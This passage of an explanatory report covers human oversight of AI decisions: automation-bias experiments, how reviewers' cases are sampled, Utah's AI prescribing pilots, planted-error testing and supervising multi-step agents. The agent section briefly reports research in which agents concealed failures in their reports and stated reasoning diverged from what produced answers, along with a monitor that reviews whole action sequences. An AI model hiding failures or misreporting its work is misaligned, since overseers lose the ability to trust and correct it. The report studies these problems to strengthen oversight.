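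In Britain, whether a decision counts as solely automated could differ from one applicant to the next. If the clerk studies 20 borderline files and accepts the system's decision on the other 180 without studying them, those 180 decisions are solely automated. The lender could acknowledge this, provide the safeguards for those 180 applicants and give the clerk more than 20 minutes for each borderline file, which would probably be better than pretending to review everybody. If these were requests for medical care in California, the clerk could not refuse any of them without a clinical licence, however careful the review.

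To find out whether the review is real, an inspector could first check the logs. They should show that the clerk opened the applicant's file as well as the score, spent time on both likely refusals and likely acceptances, and finished before the lender sent its answer. The inspector should also ask whether the clerk can change a result without a manager's permission, and whether doing so counts against a daily target.

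The override record is more revealing. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject outputs and why, and to flag routine agreement. A perfect reviewer of a system that is right 98% of the time would agree with it 98% of the time, so frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that review is failing. But at that accuracy the clerk would see about four wrong recommendations a day, or 80 in a 20-day working month, and a clerk who changed nothing all month would have missed them all. Somebody independent should check a sample of any overrides, since changing results at random would also look like active review.

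Even a good override record does not show how much the clerk relies on the score. The lender could test this by hiding the score and the recommendation for a random sample of applications. Suppose the clerk refuses 97% of low-scoring applicants when the score is visible. If the clerk still refuses 95% when it is hidden, the clerk is reaching much the same result from the file alone. If the rate drops to 60%, the score is causing many of the refusals.

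## Designing the reviewer's job so that errors are caught

A reviewer with all the training and authority these laws require can still miss most of a system's errors. Much depends on what reviewers see and in what order, how much time they have for each case, and whether anyone else is monitoring the system as a whole.

### Two layers around a head scan

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. They first separate the work from its oversight. The *task layer* contains the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules they work under. The *oversight layer* contains the people whose role is to reduce the work's risks, along with their own tools, rules and working time.

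One of the paper's examples is an AI tool that looks for acute bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the result and decides on treatment, often in a hurry. All of this belongs to the task layer. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. Software supports them by recording diagnoses and flagging possible mistakes.

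The same person can work in both layers. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is doing the task, and becomes an overseer when they override a wrong result. The table shows the four steps of oversight for one scan and for the tool as a whole.

| Step | One patient's scan (real-time) | The tool as a whole (systemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The radiologist sees that the tool has missed a bleed | The safety officer follows error trends on a dashboard |
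| Assess the risk | The radiologist judges that the miss endangers the patient | The safety officer asks whether the misses form a pattern |
| Decide | The radiologist overrides the tool | A governance committee limits the tool to certain patients |
| Intervene | The radiologist corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends some uses and informs the vendor |

An example of compliance oversight would be a compliance officer using patients' reports to make the hospital have the model retrained. The columns also need to be connected. Otherwise, a radiologist could correct ten missed bleeds in a month without the safety officer hearing about any of them. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a process with two official overseers and a risk that neither would feel responsible.

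They describe three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In *handover*, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person and system together outperform either one alone. For the head scans, handover requires radiologists who can still read a scan unaided and know when to do so. Error detection requires them to find a bleed that the tool missed. Synergy also requires them to leave the tool's correct results alone. A hospital cannot tell whether its reviewers are succeeding until it has chosen among these aims.

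### When the system gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when a system deteriorates while they are using it. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors, though the researchers describe them all as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system they were told was 96% accurate.

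In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The second arrangement is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they see the machine's answer. It also let the researchers measure how well people did unaided.

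The accuracy of people working with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided answers, whose accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the participants' accuracy of 58% was also their catch rate. With only two possible answers, tossing a coin would have caught 50% of the errors, and anyone who realised what was happening could have caught them all by reversing every recommendation. Participants who judged first caught 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the true gap could be close to zero, but nothing suggests that judging first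 helped.

Only six participants (12.5%) reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

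The experiment has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The blocks always came in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The last block changed two things at once, the AI's reliability and the match between sound and picture. Real malfunctions may be subtler or intermittent. A doctor at a bedside would also have more to go on than a recording and a few patient details, but might be tired and have other patients waiting.

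### Wrong advice and the order of judgement

Other experiments confirm that wrong advice misleads doctors, including senior ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

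Reviewers trained in the use of AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Doctors offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than doctors offered error-free suggestions. The score covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

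Judging first did protect trainee teachers from misleading AI advice in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them 12 classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of which were sound and half misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random. Participants chose both a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as right only if both matched an expert panel's choice.

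*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with a strong AI and 70 US physicians. Both groups scored above the 75% that physicians achieved with conventional resources, and the order made no significant difference to the overall score.

| Experiment | AI's advice | Score when people judged first | Score when people saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Always wrong | 52% | 65% |
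| Yan, misleading advice | Always wrong | 54% | 37% |
| Yan, sound advice | Always right | 65% | 66% |
| Everett and colleagues | Mostly good | 82% | 85% |

The last two rows make sense because judging first protects against bad advice, so it helps little when the advice is good. It may even do harm if people cling to their first answer. Everett and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's advice first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

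The first two rows are harder to reconcile. One likely reason for the difference is that the trainee teachers committed to an argument as well as an answer, and could check the AI's advice against a written scenario. Someone who has judged a faint sound to be normal has much less evidence to weigh against a supposedly 96% accurate system that disagrees. The teachers also received a mix of good and bad advice, while the heart-sound participants began with a mostly reliable system whose accuracy then collapsed. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so this explanation is a conjecture. Yan's result also calls for caution because the participants came from one university, Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the same panel that set the right answers also reviewed the misleading advice.

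Having reviewers judge first produces an independent answer, but they can still abandon it. In the heart-sound experiment, people's first answers were better than their final ones from the second block on.

### What explanations add

An explanation could help a reviewer by exposing flaws in the system's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who had no AI. Seeing a diagnosis alone, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, brought no significant improvement.

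Much of that gain may have come from better advice. The step-by-step version was right in 80% of cases, the bare diagnosis in 75% and the first item on the list in 65%. The step-by-step group kept its lead in an analysis that adjusted for these differences, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about 30% of the time, much the same as those who saw hardly any explanation. Those who saw the list followed its wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Listing alternatives seems to have made the top entry more persuasive.

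*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that giving people written reasons for the AI's advice made them more likely to err when the AI was wrong, while highlighting the relevant passages did not. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text with 22 clinicians and found no difference in accuracy. However, the clinicians were right more than 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. They trusted the highlighted text most, which may not be an advantage in a tool for reviewers.

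An interface can also seem to improve checking when it only changes how often people accept the AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that breaking AI advice into its components changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Such a change raises or lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, so anyone testing an explanation should measure both.

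The most useful explanations are probably those that make checking easier. According to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, AI hints helped when they narrowed a long text down to one specific hypothesis that people could verify. Similarly, when a tool highlights a region on a head scan, the radiologist can check there for blood. The highlighting doesn't help with a bleed that the tool missed.

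### Giving the reviewer independent information

The best practical evidence for keeping the reviewer's judgement separate from the AI's comes from breast screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a German programme in which radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing any warning from the AI. If a radiologist found nothing but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again at a marked region.

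Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group and rejected more than half, which suggests that they were not simply obeying the AI. The 1,077 alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although a second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the control group, without asking more women to return for tests. They chose when to use the AI, so the comparison between the groups depends on statistical adjustment.

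A stricter version hides the AI's result from the radiologists altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such Swedish-led design, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. In both programmes a disagreement leads to further review, whereas in the heart-sound experiment it could end with one person quietly giving way.

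The reviewer's opinion may also bias the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before it considered the physician's answer, but they saw signs that it anchored on that answer anyway. Running the AI before giving it the reviewer's opinion would be safer.

An organisation can check whether the separation works by storing both the first and the final answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who judged first and then saw the AI's answer corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. If reviewers spoil almost as many answers as they correct, they are giving up good judgements. Another warning sign is a first answer that takes two seconds and is always "normal".

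### Time and authority

Reviewers need time mainly for the cases that are hard to check. In the German programme, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 99 seconds for those with an alert. An average across all cases would hide this difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. If a deadline is generous only for simple cases, reviewers may therefore check difficult ones in name only.

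In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses.

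Logs can reveal that reviewers have too little time, either because hard cases take no longer than easy ones or because reviewers stop overriding the AI as the queue grows. However, more time will not fix every failure. The participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and still made mistakes.

Reviewers with formal authority to override a result may still face small obstacles to using it. If accepting a result takes one click but overriding it takes a form and a conversation with a manager, an hourly case target will push reviewers to accept. Accepting and overriding should take similar effort. Signs that reviewers lack real authority include writing doubts in the notes but accepting the result anyway, and having their overrides routinely reversed by managers.

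Reviewers also need good grounds for overruling the AI. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation reached the right diagnosis only 32% of the time. It therefore helps to let reviewers pass a case to a colleague instead of accepting or rejecting the recommendation. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice are less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. Reviewers might pass on more cases if the form offered that option before showing the advice. If hardly anyone uses it, reviewers are probably deciding some cases they are unsure about.

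### Signals of uncertainty

A system can direct a reviewer's attention by showing which outputs are doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

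The trial cannot separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light. The heart-sound experiment gives a reason to prefer a signal for each case, since a general figure stays the same while the system deteriorates. But a traffic light can also mislead, because models with similar training may make the same mistake and all rate it as safe. Uncaught errors would then be concentrated among the green cases, so an organisation should have somebody independently check a share of those as well as the red ones.

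### Watching the system separately

Individual reviewers are poorly placed to notice a system's errors, even when they see the results of their decisions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and judged it more effective in the first group. Treating the two groups differently also made it harder for them to see that the labels were wrong.

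Someone who looks at all the cases together can notice changes that individual reviewers miss. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the reported accuracy implies that participants disagreed with the AI at most 29% of the time. In the last block, they disagreed 58% of the time. Most participants noticed no change in the system, but a monitor who only counted disagreements would have seen them at least double.

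A system that has passed its tests still needs monitoring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader did in 115,973 past mammograms. When researchers then ran it at 12 British screening sites, without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold.

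Separate monitoring fails if it assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct, as DWP's performance figure for its benefit model does. If a tool missed some bleeds and the radiologist overlooked the same ones, their record would still look perfect. To find problems before a patient's family does, the safety officer needs evidence independent of both, such as later scans or a diagnosis by somebody who never saw the tool's answer.

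## Choosing how many cases a person checks

An organisation with thousands of cases a week may not have enough reviewers to check them all carefully. It can have a person check every case, the cases with the most at stake, the cases where the system is least certain, or a random sample, and different errors will go undetected under each option.

### Four ways to choose the cases

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 prescriptions for acne and gets 20 of them wrong. It gives each prescription a confidence score, which estimates the chance that it is right, and the scores are accurate on average. Of the 20 wrong prescriptions, 11 are among the 100 with the lowest scores and 9 are among the other 900. A hundred of the patients are pregnant or take other medicines, and 4 of their prescriptions are wrong.

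| Cases the person checks | Number of checks | Errors among them | What the person misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 20 | Errors the reviewer does not recognise |
| Highest stakes | 100 | 4 | Errors in cases that look minor |
| Lowest confidence | 100 | 11 | Confident errors |
| Random sample | 100 | About 2 | Most errors of every kind |

A reviewer who checks every case sees all 20 errors but will probably still miss some. Checking every case also takes ten times as much work as the other approaches, and the reviewer could introduce errors into the 980 correct prescriptions.

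Selecting cases by stakes finds few errors but may prevent the most harm, since some mistakes matter more than others, such as prescribing the wrong cream to a pregnant patient. It only works if the organisation knows the stakes beforehand, so a patient who doesn't mention a pregnancy is grouped with the ordinary cases.

Selecting by uncertainty finds the most errors per check, but the nine confident errors never reach the reviewer. Even though the scores are accurate, about nine of 900 prescriptions that are each 99% likely to be right will be wrong. Real scores can be less reliable, since the system calculates its confidence from the same evidence as its answer. If a photograph of rosacea, a different skin condition, closely resembles the acne in the training data, the system may prescribe an acne cream with high confidence. It may well do the same for the next patient with rosacea, and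 no reviewer will see either case.

A random sample does little to protect individual patients, because nine out of ten prescriptions go unchecked. But it can reveal errors in cases where the system was confident, and it gives a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong. Checking only the low-confidence cases would overstate the error rate, since 11% of them are wrong compared with 2% overall.

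Combining these approaches usually makes sense. A reviewer with time for 100 checks per thousand cases could spend 80 on the lowest scores and 20 on a random sample of the 900 high-scoring prescriptions. One sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one confident error, but the chance rises to 95% over 15 such samples. The borderline cases could go to a domain expert, as Gaube and colleagues suggest.

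The choice can also have legal consequences, since spot checks do not satisfy the British regulator's draft guidance on human involvement.

### Utah's three stages

Utah is testing a gradual move from checking every case to checking a sample. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions. The system can choose only from treatments the company has approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It doesn't prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

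The pilot needs special permission because practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants that permission by relaxing specified rules for 12 months, and makes clear that the state is not endorsing the product. Nolla must follow a safety protocol attached to the agreement.

| Stage | Patients | What a physician checks | When the physician can catch an error |
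|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | Before it can do harm |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Prescriptions the system has already issued, in daily reviews | Perhaps after the patient has started treatment |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A weekly sample | Days later, and only if the case is in the sample |

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, gives the figure of about 500 further patients in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Physicians are in the loop only during the first stage.

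The pilot also selects cases by how much is at stake. Fadul says the company's clinicians handle anything other than topical treatments, and that patients who are not getting the results they want are referred to a clinician. Weekly check-ins help identify these patients. The check-ins may also reveal errors that a sample misses, but only if the patient notices that something is wrong and is still using the app.

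Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A clinician then reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it, and later physicians check only a random sample of about 10%. The system must also pass a case to a physician if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information.

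In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board sent the state a letter urging it to suspend the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The state refused, arguing that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It also said that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

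### What 100 cases without an error can show

If a system is wrong in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

We can also use a clean run, in which the person finds no errors, to estimate how high the error rate could plausibly be. The usual method is to find the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For 100 cases, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation.

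| Cases with no error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

So even if Nolla's first 100 patients all receive the right prescription, the result would be compatible with 300 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 cases without an error, or 473 with one error. Regulators could set the standard first and then calculate how many patients the stage needs, instead of starting with a round number.

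Moving on after 100 patients is still defensible for acne creams, because many mistakes would do limited harm and physicians continue to review prescriptions in the second stage. It would be much harder to defend for a drug whose first dose could be dangerous.

The bound also applies only to the group as a whole. If the 100 patients are divided equally among five treatments, each treatment has only 20 cases, and a clean record for any one of them is consistent with an error rate of almost 14%. If the system does worse on darker skin and few of the first patients have dark skin, the problem could easily go unnoticed in the total. Doctronic's rule of 250 renewals per drug class is better in this respect, because a good record with one class cannot make up for a lack of evidence about another.

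A pilot with no disagreements is unlikely anyway. Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the pilot's disagreement rate is close to 4%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 100 patients is only about 2%. Someone then has to decide whether the clinician or the system was right in each disagreement. If there were four disagreements in 100 patients and the system was wrong in all of them, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

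Fadul also says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Another 100 cases add very little precision to an estimate based on that many. They are useful for testing situations the earlier cases may not have covered, such as new patients sending photographs taken in poor light, or a pharmacy receiving the wrong instructions.

### Agreement between the physician and the system

All these calculations assume that the physician recognises every error. If the physician recognises only 70%, the upper bound after 100 cases with no errors found rises from 3.0% to 4.2%, and a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 50% chance of appearing perfect. A catch rate of 70% may be too high, given that participants in the heart-sound experiment caught only 58% of the errors when the AI was always wrong.

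Utah's reporting rules for Doctronic rely heavily on comparisons with physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the system, separately for renewals it accepts and renewals it denies. The separation is useful because an overall rate can hide mistaken denials. If physicians agree with 98% of 950 acceptances but only 60% of 50 denials, overall agreement is still about 96%, although 20 patients may have gone without medicine they needed.

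Agreement rates don't capture errors that the system and the physician both missed. Hooper Lundy reports that incidents in the Doctronic pilot have ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", but this was measured against the supervising clinicians' decisions, so it is reassuring only about the errors they noticed.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by putting outputs it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

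Suppose reviewers correct 42 of 60 planted errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. If they corrected 14 of 20 instead, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be much wider, from 48% to 85%.

The organisation can use this result to correct its estimate of the system's error rate. If the same reviewers found seven real errors in 500 cases, there were probably about ten, because seven is 70% of ten. The uncertainty in the catch rate widens that estimate to a range of about 9 to 12, and the true range is wider still because the number of errors found also depends partly on chance. If the reviewers found no errors in 500 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

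The accuracy of the adjustment depends on how realistic the planted errors are. A prescription for ten times the normal dose is easy to spot, and a test full of such mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. The best source is the system's own past errors, in roughly their usual proportions. For Nolla, these might include a missed allergy, a cream unsuitable for the patient's skin, or a photograph that shows something other than acne. Specialists should agree in advance that each answer is wrong. Even then, the test cannot cover kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet.

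Adding 60 planted errors to the first 100 patients would make more than a third of the queue wrong, and any physician would notice. Spread over 600 patients, the errors would still make up 9% of the queue, far more than the system's own errors are likely to. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high. Spreading the test over several months reduces the problem but delays the result.

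No planted error should reach a patient. In Nolla's first stage, an approved prescription goes to the patient or a pharmacy, so test cases must use fictitious patients, and the system must block any test prescription the physician approves. In the later stages, the organisation can add a fictitious record to the day's reviews without issuing anything. Reviewers should also get extra time for test cases, so that the tests don't reduce the number of real cases they check.

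Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests and what the organisation will do with the results, but not which cases are tests. Telling them will probably make them more alert, which is good for patients, but the tests will then measure how reviewers perform when they expect tests. The organisation should therefore keep planting a few errors for as long as the review continues. If it punishes people for every miss, they may start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise the false override rate. The organisation could detect this by including some cases that specialists have confirmed as right. It should also tell reviewers afterwards which errors they missed.

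Ideally, someone outside the company would run the test. Fadul advises Nolla and is also one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Nolla's agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce allows it to share patient data, without names, with state-vetted auditors for purposes that include statistical validation. Such an auditor could choose which errors to plant and keep the answer key.

### When to tighten the checks again

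A random sample can show that a system has got worse, but a small one takes longer to do so. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The next week's sample has a 36% chance of containing no errors. If the physician starts closer checks after finding three or more errors in four weeks, or 80 prescriptions, they will detect the change 77% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate is still 1%. These figures again assume that the physician spots every error.

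How much a sample reveals depends on the number of cases in it, not the percentage checked. Doctronic's 10% would be 20 cases if the system made 200 renewals and 2,000 if it made 20,000. A small programme may need to check a much larger share to learn as much as a large one.

Some changes justify tighter checks before any errors appear, because the earlier evidence no longer describes the system in use.

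| What has changed | A sensible response |
|---|---|
| The company updates the model | Run the new version on stored cases, have a physician examine every answer that differs, then return to approval of each prescription for a fixed number of patients |
| The system takes on new patients or drugs | Check every case in the new group while continuing to sample the others |
| Errors in the sample pass the threshold | Check every case until somebody finds the cause |
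| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Reduce their workload or redesign the review, since more checks of the same quality may not help |

The second row may soon apply in Utah, where Fadul told KSL he hopes the system will eventually treat patients from the age of 13. Six hundred adults would provide little evidence about teenagers, so physicians should approve each teenager's prescription at first, even if the adult programme is going well.

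The organisation should write these triggers down before it relaxes its checks. In the Doctronic pilot, the state says it can modify or cancel the arrangement if the company misses its safety benchmarks. Under the Nolla agreement, all parties, including Nolla, must sign any change to the safety protocol. If the protocol lacks a trigger for returning to full review, the state would need Nolla's consent to add one, possibly just after something had gone wrong.

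## Supervising AI agents that act in many steps

The work of an *AI agent* is harder to review than acne prescriptions, which a physician can judge one at a time. An agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. If a charity asks an agent to tidy its donor records, it might search three databases, write a program, merge hundreds of entries and email the fundraising team. The finished list may look fine even if one of those steps deleted something important.

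### More steps than a person can read

According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, what it sends to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software. All of this appears faster than anyone can read it, and the volume grows with every extra agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

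Checking every step separately may not be enough either. An agent might copy donors' addresses into a folder and, an hour later, share that folder with a printing company. Each step is routine, and only somebody who remembers the first would object to the second. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company met this problem with a model that worked for long periods. OpenAI paused staff access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole series of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

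Many overseers rely on the agent's own account of its work, and experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, and other research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what had produced its answer. If an agent reports to a fundraiser that it "merged 400 duplicates, no problems", the fundraiser still needs to check the log to see what happened to the records.

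The person overseeing an agent is often its user, unlike the benefits employee or the physician in Utah, whose job is to review. A user wants the task finished, and every pause delays it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an output approve it. Someone working alone with an agent can't follow that advice, but an organisation can require a second person to approve the few actions that could do serious harm.

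### How oversight could wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. One cause is *approval fatigue*, in which users stop reading an agent's permission requests because there are so many and almost all are harmless.

People may also lose *situation awareness*, their understanding of what the system is doing and what that means. A developer who only approved an agent's changes may have to work out during an emergency why each part of the program is there, which a developer who wrote it would already know. Over time, people who no longer do a task themselves can lose the skill to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

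The effects could also spread to the model, because developers often use people's approval to train it. If tired users approve confident reports that are easy to skim, training may favour such reports, making careful review even less likely. This last step is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential loop.

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. By then the operator may be out of practice, even though an unusual failure calls for more skill than normal operation.

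Watching for failures is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for checking those decisions, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

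*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that systems had become faster and more reliable since 1983 but that the ironies remained. Bainbridge's operator had too little to look at, while the user of an agent may have a hundred requests to answer. But when an agent runs unattended for an hour, its user has the same problem as Bainbridge's operator.

### What researchers have measured

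The best measurement of skill loss among the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop is about 60 patients per 1,000, with a plausible range of 16 to 105.

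This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. It also concerns doctors working without the tool, so a hospital that always uses the tool might still find more adenomas than it used to.

The evidence on situation awareness is older. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people made navigation decisions with an automated adviser, and those who had relied on it most heavily were slower to decide once it failed. A more recent and much-discussed study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Because it measured them while they were writing, it doesn't show whether they had become worse at catching errors.

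Mitchell and colleagues base their account of approval fatigue mostly on what people say about their own work. One developer calls the constant approvals "stultifying", and another describes babysitting the outputs. These accounts are good evidence that the job is tedious, but they don't measure how many harmful actions people approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explores the consequences using a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, asking about every action is less safe than asking about some of them, because after three hundred harmless requests the reviewer approves a harmful one too. The result depends on the assumed rate at which attention falls, and no human reviewers took part.

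None of this research followed people over months of supervising agents and tested their abilities at the end. The claim that supervising agents weakens those abilities is therefore a plausible extrapolation from other kinds of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but people may still learn to supervise agents better with experience.

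### How people supervise a coding agent

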